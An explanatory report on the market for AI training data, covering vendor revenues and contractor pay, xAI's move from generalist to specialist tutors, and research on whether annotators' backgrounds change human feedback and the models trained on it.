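The other large vendors have sold training data for longer. Surge AI, founded in 2020, had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, and Reuters reported in 2025 that it had contracted with over a million labelers. Scale AI's 2024 revenue was about $870 million, according to Bloomberg. Meta later bought 49% of the company, and several customers reportedly left. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that some of them went to Mercor. Turing, which started by finding remote programmers for American companies, announced in March 2025 that its annualized revenue had reached $300 million.

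| Company | Earlier business | Workforce | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Hiring overseas engineers | About 30,000 a week, from a network of over 5 million | $614 million in the first half of 2026 |
| Handshake | Job site for graduates | Students, graduates and professionals | Nearly $1 billion, annualized, 2026 |
| Surge AI | Labeling for search and moderation | Over 1 million labelers, 2025 | About $1.2 billion in 2024 |
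| Scale AI | Labeling for self-driving cars | Over 700,000 degree holders | About $870 million in 2024 |
| Turing | Hiring remote programmers | Mainly programmers at first | $300 million, annualized, announced in 2025 |

The workforce figures differ too much in date and definition for a ranking, and they are also partly advertising. Scale describes its 700,000 workers as "M.A.'s, Ph.D.'s, and college graduates", a description that would cover most of the Kenyans WageIndicator surveyed. Surge promotes a much more select group, including Supreme Court litigators, principals from the consulting firm McKinsey and platinum-selling recording artists, but its advertising doesn't show how much of the work they do.

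### Advertised pay and actual earnings

Pay varies widely between companies, even for the same profession. *The AI Training Rate Card*, an analysis of job advertisements by the job board AITraining.jobs, compared roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents in early December 2026. The median advertised pay was $300 an hour at Surge and $24 at Volga Partners, a smaller company. For medicine and nursing, the median was $180 at Handshake and $37 at Invisible, another data vendor. Differences in seniority and specialty probably explain some of the gap.

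The median advertised rate across all kinds of work was $50 an hour, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*. Advertised rates don't show how many hours of work a contractor will get.

Mercor's figures suggest that its workers earned roughly $525 a week on average (two-thirds of $614 million, divided among 30,000 people over 26 weeks). At $50 an hour, that is between ten and eleven hours of work a week. Someone who worked that much all year would earn about $27,000. The true average could well be lower, since Mercor was growing quickly and may have had more than 30,000 people working by June.

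American data workers without expert contracts don't earn much less in a year than those with them, but they work far more hours. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter of them relied on public assistance, and 66% spent at least three unpaid hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks.

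### xAI dismisses its generalists

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the change from generalists to specialists unusually openly. It employs many of the people who train its chatbot, Grok, and calls them AI tutors, while its rivals rely mostly on contractors from other firms. On September 12, 2025, it dismissed at least 500 of them. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* reports that xAI said it was shrinking its team of generalists and would "immediately surge" its specialist team tenfold.

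The generalists had moved between projects, reviewing video, audio and long pieces of writing and working on Grok's personality. According to Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month*, xAI gave workers less than 24 hours to finish tests that would determine their future roles. It dismissed the first workers on the day the tests were due. Three days later a manager told the remaining staff that the cuts were over, and within hours xAI dismissed more than a hundred others. Many of them appeared to be on international contracts through outside agencies, so the cuts may also have made the team more American.

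xAI didn't require a degree for every specialist role. It advertised for people to work on science and finance, but also on "Memes and Headline Commentary" and Grok's "Personality and Behavior". In one test, workers had to rank posts on X from "Weak" to "Banger". xAI was therefore still paying people for judgments of taste and tone, which probably affect a chatbot's manner more than a banker's corrections do. The new roles paid $45 to $100 an hour, up from $35 to $65.

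xAI was still recruiting in March 2026, when it was looking for portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). On June 3, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported a hiring freeze that covered these specialists and called it a potential shift in how xAI develops its technology.

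The freeze is weak evidence that xAI needed fewer experts. *Elon Musk's xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok 'AI Tutors'* (Bhowmik, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that the human resources department had more applications than it could process and that sources did not expect the pause to be permanent.

It is also unclear whether xAI reached its tenfold target. About 900 people remained on its internal chat system after the September cuts, most of them probably tutors. A tenfold increase would bring that to around 9,000, but nine months later Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) described a team with "hundreds of experts". If the target referred only to specialists, and xAI had only a few dozen of them in September, hundreds could be enough to meet it.

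### What an expert writes

The Verge and New York feature follows a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who turned to Mercor after AI automated much of the work in her field, content marketing. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of the feature, recounts that she joined several hundred people who were inventing questions a user might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed list of what made it ideal. A task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

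Suppose a doctor writes this question: "I'm 68 and take warfarin. I fell and hit my head this morning and now have a headache. Can I take ibuprofen?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, so a blow to the head can cause dangerous bleeding in the brain. The doctor then writes a rubric, a list of five criteria, and gives each a weight.

Model answer A warns that ibuprofen and warfarin together raise the risk of bleeding, recommends acetaminophen instead, and suggests seeing a doctor if the headache lasts more than two days. Model answer B is only two sentences long. It tells the man to go to an emergency department now and tell the staff that he takes warfarin.

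| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to get emergency care now | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Tells him not to take ibuprofen | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Does not tell him to change his warfarin dose himself | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tells him to mention warfarin to the hospital staff | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Explains why the two drugs are dangerous together | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 12 (48%) | 17 (68%) |

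Answer A responds to the question, and what it says about ibuprofen is correct. Someone without medical training could easily prefer it, because its fault is an omission, which is hard to notice without knowing what should be there. Each answer meets three of the five criteria, so they would tie if all the criteria counted equally. B scores higher because the doctor gave more weight to the criteria it meets.

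Different weights can reverse the result, as with the letters to the landlord. If another doctor gave the warning about ibuprofen 12 points, A would win 58% to 55%. Experts therefore supply facts and also value judgments, such as how much a missed emergency matters compared with a missed drug interaction.

At Handshake's median advertised rate for medicine, three hours of work on this rubric would cost $540. The same amount would buy about 415 comparisons at the crowdworker's price of $1.30 each, though the developer can reuse the rubric.

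Some people on expert platforms do work other than writing rubrics. In her next job for Mercor, Katya graded chatbots' conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practicing their English. She judged how well the chatbots followed instructions and whether their tone was suitable. The job resembled the older generalist work, but Mercor had found her through a search for professionals.

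### How long the work lasts

Mercor's annualized revenue reached $2 billion in June 2026, and the company expected $2.8 billion by the end of the year, according to 茄子. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she joined it, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money for the first and last months' rent on an apartment.

A vendor can grow even when its contractors' jobs are very short. Suppose every project lasts three months and a vendor starts 20% more projects each quarter. Its revenue about doubles in a year, while a contractor has to find new work four times. The vendor may also need different people each time. The feature lists advertisements for chefs, private investigators, police sergeants, wildlife scientists and experts in "North American early to mid-teen humor". Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United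 States, all with tasks on which nobody has yet evaluated a model, so vendors have many fields left to recruit from.

Contractors often suspect that projects end because the model has learned the task. This is plausible, since a developer has little reason to buy more examples of something its model already does well. But Katya couldn't tell, because she never learned who the client was or what the project was for. Clients also leave for other reasons. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. The suspension matters a great deal to Mercor, which got about 91% of its revenue in the first half of the year from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

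Developers are also buying data that needs fewer expert judgments. In July, Mercor agreed to acquire Deeptune, which builds copies of business software where AI agents can practice. If the software can check whether an agent completed a task, nobody has to grade each attempt. *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate* (Dina, 2026) describes a company that sells real business records for training agents. Employees created those records while doing their jobs, so developers don't have to hire experts to invent examples. Mercor, which has a large financial interest in demand for experts, maintains that they remain irreplaceable in complex, high-stakes fields such as law.

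Mercor's forecasts imply that contractors will receive a smaller share of its revenue. It expects its gross margin, the part left after paying contractors and other direct costs, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. Direct costs would fall from 67% of revenue to 44%, so revenue would have to grow by about half to keep total payments to contractors at their current level. Mercor expects to grow by more than that, so its forecast is consistent with more expert work overall. That growth would not prevent an individual contractor, such as a copywriter, from losing work after two days.

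### How experts differ from the earlier annotators

The two groups differ less in education than the word "expert" implies. Most of the earlier annotators who answered surveys had degrees. The newer recruits more often have a professional license, a doctorate or years of experience in a particular job. A Kenyan graduate who compared chatbot answers may be as well educated as an American copywriter on Mercor, but neither could do the work of the doctor who wrote the rubric about warfarin.

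The vendors don't break down their headline contractor figures by nationality. In early December, only 18% of the roles on AITraining.jobs were open to applicants worldwide. The other 82% had some geographical limit, but that includes any roles restricted to countries such as India or Kenya. Surge's Supreme Court litigators, the demand for civil rights attorneys, and Handshake's origin as a job site for American college students suggest that many of the experts are in the United States. Programmers may be more international, since Mercor and Turing both started by recruiting engineers abroad. The expert workforce is probably more American than the group behind InstructGPT, but no more so than Anthropic's early annotators, who all lived in the United States.

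Income is harder to compare. Expert rates are far above what Anthropic paid its red-teamers in 2022, but an hourly rate is weak evidence of a person's wealth. A surgeon who does this work in their spare time and a laid-off journalist who needs it to pay rent may see the same advertisement, and their views on money, risk or employers could be quite different.

Language requirements have probably changed least. Employers on AITraining.jobs ask for English more often than any other language, and both OpenAI and Anthropic relied mainly on English speakers in 2022. The median advertised rate for English work ranges from $12 an hour on one platform to $160 on another, which suggests that the category includes both generalists and experts.

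The vendors could supply much of the missing information. Mercor's automated interviewer asked Katya specific questions about her résumé, and the company required a background check before she could start. Mercor must therefore know roughly where its contractors live, what they studied and which jobs they have held.

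## Do people from different backgrounds give different feedback?

Where annotators live, how old they are and what they studied can affect a chatbot only if people who differ in these ways judge answers differently. On average, they do differ in what they consider offensive, unsafe or in line with their values. But most of these differences are modest, and people disagree with members of their own group almost as often as with outsiders. Researchers have relied mainly on online panels, so there is very little direct evidence about data workers in Kenya or the Philippines.

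### Which chatbot people prefer

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They asked each person to have six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

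The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama 7B was seven places lower among participants from Asia, Mistral 7B was seven places higher among Africans, and PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because samples of 100 people gave very unstable rankings of the top ten models. Individuals also disagreed. Preferences varied among seven religious and seven nonreligious participants who all asked some version of "Does God exist?" Among Americans, the most popular model was the favorite only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others.

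A much bigger study of Americans and Britons found the largest differences between age groups. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people talked to two anonymous models at once and picked the better one. Across 28 models, rank within an age group differed from overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The French model Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, it came second and tenth in the same age groups.

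Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a shift of a place or two among them can reflect a tiny difference in preference. Petrova and colleagues also work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that such differences matter. The age result is still relevant to the early annotators, because the contractors who answered OpenAI's survey were much younger than Anthropic's red-teamers.

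### Offense and safety

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found social media comments in English. Each person rated 40 of about 4,500 comments on a five-point scale. The researchers grouped the countries into eight regions and collected at least three ratings of every comment from each region.

Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, sexual orientation or gender identity. One commenter complained that transgender athletes were "what feminism gets you in society". Most raters from the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found the comment offensive, while most from Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, East Asia and the group containing India did not. This split doesn't match any familiar divide between liberal and conservative countries, and with as few as three raters per region,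 it may not reflect a real cultural difference. The average spread between regions' verdicts on such comments was 0.47, which is about what eight coin flips would give for yes-or-no verdicts.

Pooling all the comments gives more reliable results. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, raters from sub-Saharan Africa scored 0.14 with one another and 0.10 with people elsewhere. Those from India and Singapore scored 0.10 in both cases. Regions therefore differ, but sharing a region gives little reason to expect two people to agree. Davani and colleagues also grouped participants by their answers to a moral values questionnaire. One of the six groups scored 0.18, higher than any region, while another scored only 0.07.

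Ratings also differ somewhat by sex, politics and ethnicity. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's answers to prompts related to gender. They report that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Ratings for emotional awareness were 44% higher from Black participants than from white participants, and 27% higher from conservatives than from liberals.

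These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they most likely describe odds, which makes the differences smaller than they look. If half of the women rated an answer above a given level of toxicity, about 45% of the men would. If half of the white participants rated an answer above a given level of emotional awareness, about 59% of the Black participants would. People also disagreed a great deal within each group. On a similar scale from chance to perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among women and the same among men.

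The size of a group difference also depends on how many items are borderline. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examined labels of sexism in tweets. The odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a white annotator, while sex, age and education made no significant difference. Yet 92% of the variation in labels came from the tweets. Both results are possible if most tweets were clearly sexist or clearly not, so that the annotator's background mattered only for the rest.

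The clearest published gap in ratings of chatbot safety is between experts and everyone else. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. In one part, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations, and the researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work. In-house safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority rating on 34% of these conversations. In 30%, the expert found the conversation unsafe and the crowd found it safe, and in 4% the reverse happened.

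These experts write guidelines for raters, so they probably applied company policy, while the crowd used its own judgment. They also differ from the doctors and lawyers whom data vendors now recruit. But the result suggests that a person's role and training can matter more than their nationality or sex. The other part of the dataset covers 990 conversations rated by 93 people in India and 80 in the United States. Aroyo and colleagues released those ratings but analyzed only the American set, so the paper doesn't show how much the two countries differed, if at all.

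### Religion, tradition and self-expression

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested preferences about values more directly. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people, in samples designed to represent the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person read 20 everyday requests, such as for travel or writing advice, and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had written or edited three of the four to reflect different values. Some sets, for example, contrasted secular with traditional answers, and others personal freedom with economic and physical security.

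In all five countries, preferences centered on the balanced answers, but many people in each country consistently leaned one way or the other. A secular Indian and a secular American could therefore want more similar answers than two Indians would.

Such differences appear in training data only if annotators can choose between answers that reflect them. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If both candidate answers are secular, religious and secular annotators may choose in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that when they sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. This rose to 60% when they asked the model to write four answers with diverse values. A developer could therefore hire a very different group of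 annotators and see little change in its data because the answers they compared were too similar.

The researchers used the second method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt.

### Accuracy and helpfulness

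People agree much more about whether a chatbot should be accurate than about whether it should reflect their values. Before the PRISM conversations, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that various qualities were important. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, and most people's ratings were fairly close to those averages. Reflecting the user's own values averaged 54, with ratings spread widely on both sides.

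Helpfulness ratings also differed between fewer groups in the study by Ali and colleagues. Men and women gave similar ratings, as did liberals and conservatives, and Black and white participants. Only age made a difference, with the odds of a higher rating about 41% lower among participants aged 51 to 60 than among the youngest.

Safety rarely decides which answer people prefer in ordinary use. When Petrova and colleagues let participants choose their own topics, 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety ended in a tie, while only 10% of comparisons on the overall winner did. This is probably because most conversations gave people nothing to object to.

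These results don't directly compare how different groups judge which of two answers is correct or follows an instruction more closely. Large differences seem unlikely when the judgment depends on a date or a word limit, because anyone can check it. But people who all value accuracy may disagree about which claims are accurate, such as claims about vaccines or elections.

Researchers have also focused on material likely to divide people. Half of the comments in D3CODE were ones that earlier raters had disagreed about, and the DICES conversations were deliberately provocative. Differences between groups should be much smaller for a developer's usual mix of requests for code, summaries and emails.

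### Group averages and individual judgments

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) found that adding annotators' sex, age, education and sexual orientation to a model that learned each person's habits didn't significantly improve its predictions of their toxicity judgments. The data covered 111,780 judgments by 5,002 Americans. If demographic groups judged text in distinctive ways, these details should have helped, but assigning people to groups at random worked as well as using their real groups. For men, the F1 score (out of 100) was 68.0 with no groups, 67.7 with the real ones and 67.6 with random ones.

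Demographics had little room to help in that test because the model already had examples of each person's judgments. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tried predicting the judgments of people the model had never seen. They combined data from 2,614 Americans who had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. Giving the model a new annotator's age, sex, race and education along with the text barely improved its predictions.

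Demographics helped the model a little with annotators it had seen before, but an ID number helped much more. The benefit of demographics came mostly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the data. The model had apparently learned to recognize individuals from their descriptions and learned little about the groups they belonged to.

Orlikowski and colleagues don't settle the question. They cite a 2023 study by Eve Fleisig and others in which knowing annotators' demographics was more useful than knowing their identity, and evidence that people are more sensitive to attacks on their own group, as when LGBTQ annotators judge homophobic comments. Neither of their own studies covered politics, religion or people outside the United States. Both did cover education, and its weak effect is relevant to hiring experts. A degree by itself may barely change how people judge tone or toxicity,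 even if professional knowledge greatly changes how they judge medical advice.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. Suppose 100 older and 100 younger annotators choose between the two letters to the landlord, one stern and one threatening. Sixty of the older annotators prefer the stern letter, as do 40 of the younger ones. Someone who assumed that every older annotator preferred the stern letter would be wrong about 40 of them.

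Age also predicts an individual's choice poorly here. A guess based on age alone is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Two people from different age groups disagree 52% of the time, only slightly more often than two people from the same group (48%). Age group accounts for only 4% of the variation in choices.

Yet a reward model trained on the older group's choices would score the stern letter higher, and one trained on the younger group's choices would score the threat higher. When opinion is almost evenly split, a trait that barely helps predict one person's choice can still determine which answer a whole pool of annotators prefers. If 90 of the older people and 80 of the younger ones had chosen the stern letter, both groups would have favored it. So the studies by Orlikowski and colleagues are good evidence against treating an annotator as a representative of their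 country or sex, but weaker evidence that changing the whole pool has no effect.

Averages can also hide a difference between groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of an angry comment about laws restricting what women can do with their bodies. Four men all rated it near or just below the middle of a five-point scale of offensiveness. Of four women, two gave the lowest rating, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups had the same average, but the women disagreed with each other far more. Eight people are too few to draw conclusions about men and women in general.

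### Answers that may not express a preference

All these comparisons assume that a rating reflects the annotator's actual preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that it often may not. They draw on decades of survey research in which people asked the same political question months apart sometimes gave nearly unrelated answers.

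A rater's response may be one of four kinds. A person with no view may answer because the task requires it, which is called a non-attitude. A person may construct a preference on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. A rating may reflect a faulty or misread task. Or it may express a real and fairly stable preference, as RLHF assumes.

To look for the first three, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where one person had rated nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of 683 such pairs, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They then examined 44 of these 136 pairs in which the prompt, model and answer were identical, and classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as problems with the task and one as a real but unsettled preference. One participant gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another participant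 rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

The researchers chose those 44 pairs because they were inconsistent, so the 57% figure can't be generalized to all human feedback. Sliders are also harder to use consistently than a choice between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many judgments probably rest on stable preferences, particularly when one answer is clearly better than the other.

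They found similar problems with judgments of harm in a dataset called PluriHarms. One annotator scored a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls at 100, the maximum, and a reworded version at 0. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Part of that gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

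If this argument is right, random answers make real differences between groups look smaller. Suppose 70% of older people and 30% of younger people truly prefer the stern letter, but half of each group answers at random. The recorded shares would be 60% and 40%, as in the earlier example. Researchers could repeat some questions to estimate how much of the disagreement within a group is this kind of noise, some of which comes from careless or rushed work.

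A measured difference can also be misleading if groups understand the question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both could answer consistently, so repeating the question wouldn't expose the problem. The ethnic difference in ratings of emotional awareness might partly come from how people understood the term, although Ali and colleagues gave everyone the same definition.

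Demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency in PluriHarms, so inconsistency probably doesn't produce group differences by itself. But groups may differ in how readily they admit to having no answer. In D3CODE, people in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose "I do not understand this message" about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. Comprehension alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the first three regions include most of the countries where English is the main language. Some participants elsewhere may have guessed instead.

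### Who took part

Few of these studies sampled people who give feedback to AI companies for a living.

| Study | People | Countries | Source of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | Prolific |
| Petrova and colleagues | 23,404 | United States, United Kingdom | Prolific |
| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 | United States, Germany | Prolific |
| Davani and colleagues | 4,309 | 21, including India, Ghana and Nigeria | Online survey panel |
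| Aroyo and colleagues | 173 and 123 | United States and India; United States only | Crowdworkers |
| Zhang and colleagues, survey | 15,000 | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India | YouGov |
| Zhang and colleagues, dataset | 3,603 | The same five | Data labeling platform |

None of these samples, except possibly PRISM's, included people from Kenya or the Philippines. Survey panelists from Ghana and Nigeria are a poor substitute for annotators in Nairobi. PRISM recruited at least 300 people each from Britain and the United States and the rest from more than 30 other countries, with an average of fewer than 30 people from each.

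Contractors also usually follow guidelines on what makes an answer good. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave their participants none, because they wanted people's own opinions. The panel results are therefore a better guide to projects like Anthropic's in 2022, which left more to annotators' own judgment.

Community Alignment comes closest to sampling the real workforce, because Zhang and colleagues hired its annotators through a data labeling platform and trained them. But they paid the annotators $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country, far more than the Kenyan data workers in WageIndicator's survey earned.

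## Does a change of annotators change the trained model?

A change of annotators can change the model if the old and new annotators disagree and their instructions leave room for their own views. In the most direct recent experiment, models trained on one demographic group's ratings differed by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points from models trained on another's. That experiment didn't compare countries, so it doesn't show what happens when work moves from Kenya or the Philippines to the United States. Models also get values from their pretraining text, and feedback only partly changes those values.

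### How the mix reaches the reward model

Suppose two groups of annotators judge the letters to the landlord. In group one, 80% prefer letter A, the stern one. In group two, only 30% do. If group one makes a share w of the comparisons, the share of all comparisons that favor A is

p = 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w)

When group one makes 70% of the comparisons, p is 0.56 + 0.09 = 0.65. If the developer then changes vendors and group one's share falls to 20%, p falls to 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, although no annotator has changed their mind.

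Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap that best fits these choices is ln(p / (1 − p)), which falls from +0.62 to −0.41. The first reward model scores the stern letter higher and the second scores the threat higher, so language models trained on them learn opposite preferences. The preference reverses when group one's share drops below 40%, the share at which p is exactly one half.

The mix has much the same effect when a different person judges each pair, because the reward model learns from thousands of similar pairs.

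The number of annotators matters much less than the mix. If 65% of annotators prefer A and a developer cuts the pool from 1,000 to 100 while keeping the same mix, the expected share preferring A is still 65%. Chance matters only when the pool is very small. If the developer picks just ten people at random, a majority will prefer B about 10% of the time. With 100 people, that almost never happens.

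The size of the effect also depends on how far apart the groups are. In every row below, group one's share falls from 70% to 20%.

| Group one prefers A | Group two prefers A | Pool before | Pool after | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 65% | 40% | +0.62 to −0.41 |
| 60% | 40% | 54% | 44% | +0.16 to −0.24 |
| 90% | 80% | 87% | 82% | +1.90 to +1.52 |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | no change |

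As with the older and younger annotators in the earlier example, a modest difference between two groups can reverse which answer the model learns to prefer if opinion is almost evenly split, but only weakens that preference if both groups clearly favor the same answer. An AI judge that takes over some of the comparisons counts as another group, with its own share of the comparisons and its own rate of choosing A.

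Instructions can shrink the effect too. Suppose the guidelines forbid threats, and four in five annotators in each group follow them while the rest choose by taste. Group one then chooses A, the stern letter, 96% of the time, and group two chooses it 86% of the time. The change of vendor lowers the pool's rate from 93% to 88%, and the reward model favors A both times. If everyone followed the rule, the change would have no effect. OpenAI's screening of InstructGPT's contractors made this kind of consistency more likely.

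Coyne describes other ways to impose one standard on a mixed pool. A developer can check annotators against "gold" answers written by its own staff, ask them which answer best fits company policy rather than which one they prefer, or have several people judge each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Majority voting can hide a large change in the pool's preferences and magnify a small one. With enough judges per pair, the label is the same whether 65% or 95% of the pool favors A, but a drop from 51% to 49% reverses it.

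### Models trained on different groups' feedback

Ali and colleagues had American and German participants rate answers about gender, then trained separate models on different groups' ratings. They compared women with men, liberals with conservatives, and white with Black participants, using equal numbers of ratings from each side. They repeated the training on seven language models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They scored the trained models' answers with GPT-4o-mini, which had agreed with human experts 85% of the time in an earlier check.

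| Feedback compared | Trait scored | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant and consistent across the seven models, but they were narrow. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not measurably change emotional awareness.

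On emotional awareness, Black and conservative participants rated the original answers higher, but the models trained on their feedback were less emotionally aware. Feedback from easily satisfied raters probably changes a model less. So a group's average rating is a poor guide to how a model trained on its feedback will behave.

These experiments replaced one group of annotators completely with another. If the effect is proportional to the share replaced, replacing half of the annotators would move a model by only about two points. The effect should also be smaller on subjects less divisive than gender.

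How the researchers handled disagreement among raters mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every toxicity rating lowered the models' toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 for only the answers all raters agreed on. The gap between using every rating and using majority votes is more than twice the gap between women's and men's feedback. Having more training examples is unlikely to be the main reason that keeping every rating worked better, because averaging left one label per answer and still lowered toxicity by 0.229.

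None of these comparisons was between Americans and Germans, but *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) separated feedback by country. The researchers started with a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on general preferences, and trained it further on PRISM ratings from one country at a time. They then tested how well it predicted the choices of other people from that country. Average accuracy across seven countries rose from 58.6% to 62.1%. Accuracy rose most for Mexico, from 51.6% to 60.9%, but fell from 64.1% to 61.8% for South Africa, the only African country of the seven.

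The average gain doesn't show that countries differ, because training on any PRISM ratings might help a model predict other PRISM ratings. A better test would check whether a reward model trained on Canadians' ratings predicts Mexicans' choices worse than one trained on Mexicans' ratings.

The experiment suggests that an existing reward model is hard to shift. On pairs where people's choices contradicted the original model, the retrained models predicted the choice correctly only 27% of the time. Training only on these pairs raised this to 63%, but accuracy on all choices fell to 47%, which is below chance. A developer who adds a new vendor's comparisons to an old reward model may therefore see less change than one who trains a new model from scratch.

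Developers can also change a model without replacing any annotators, by giving some more weight than others. MultiPref, a public dataset, records which of its 227 annotators made each comparison. The method in *RE-PO* (2025) uses such records to estimate how reliable each annotator is and gives the unreliable ones less influence. This raised a Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% on a standard test with an AI judge.

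### Whose opinions do tuned models express?

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared finished models' opinions with the public's in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They gave nine models multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared the probability a model gave to each option with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. A score of 1 would be a perfect match. The table shows some of the scores for davinci, a base model from OpenAI, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback.

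| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model matched low earners best, and it matched liberals and conservatives almost equally well. The tuned model was closer to liberals and high earners than to conservatives and low earners, but it matched all four groups less well than the base model did. It usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, such as approving of Joe Biden, while people within each group disagree.

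OpenAI's tuned models also came closest to the views of well-educated people, and most of the InstructGPT contractors surveyed had degrees. This is weak evidence that the contractors caused the shift, because Pew's respondents live in the United States and few of those contractors were American. Santurkar and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion, since OpenAI hadn't disclosed the annotators or data behind its products. A model that the Israeli company AI21 Labs had tuned with human feedback showed no such shift.

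*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) tested open models before and after tuning. In one test, models read transcripts of a guessing game and had to name the secret word. The base models did about equally badly whether the players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Tuning helped with all three but most with American English, widening the gap from about one percentage point to as much as 17.

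Most of that gap opened while the models were learning to imitate example answers, before any preference training. At that stage, one model based on Mistral gained 29 points on American English, 20 on Nigerian English and 15 on Indian English. The people who write or choose the examples may therefore matter more for dialect than the people who compare answers.

Tuning also moved models closer to American opinion than to opinion in China, Jordan or Nigeria. American annotators may not be the cause, because three of the four preference-tuned models had learned from GPT-4's judgments and only Llama 2 Chat had learned from people's.

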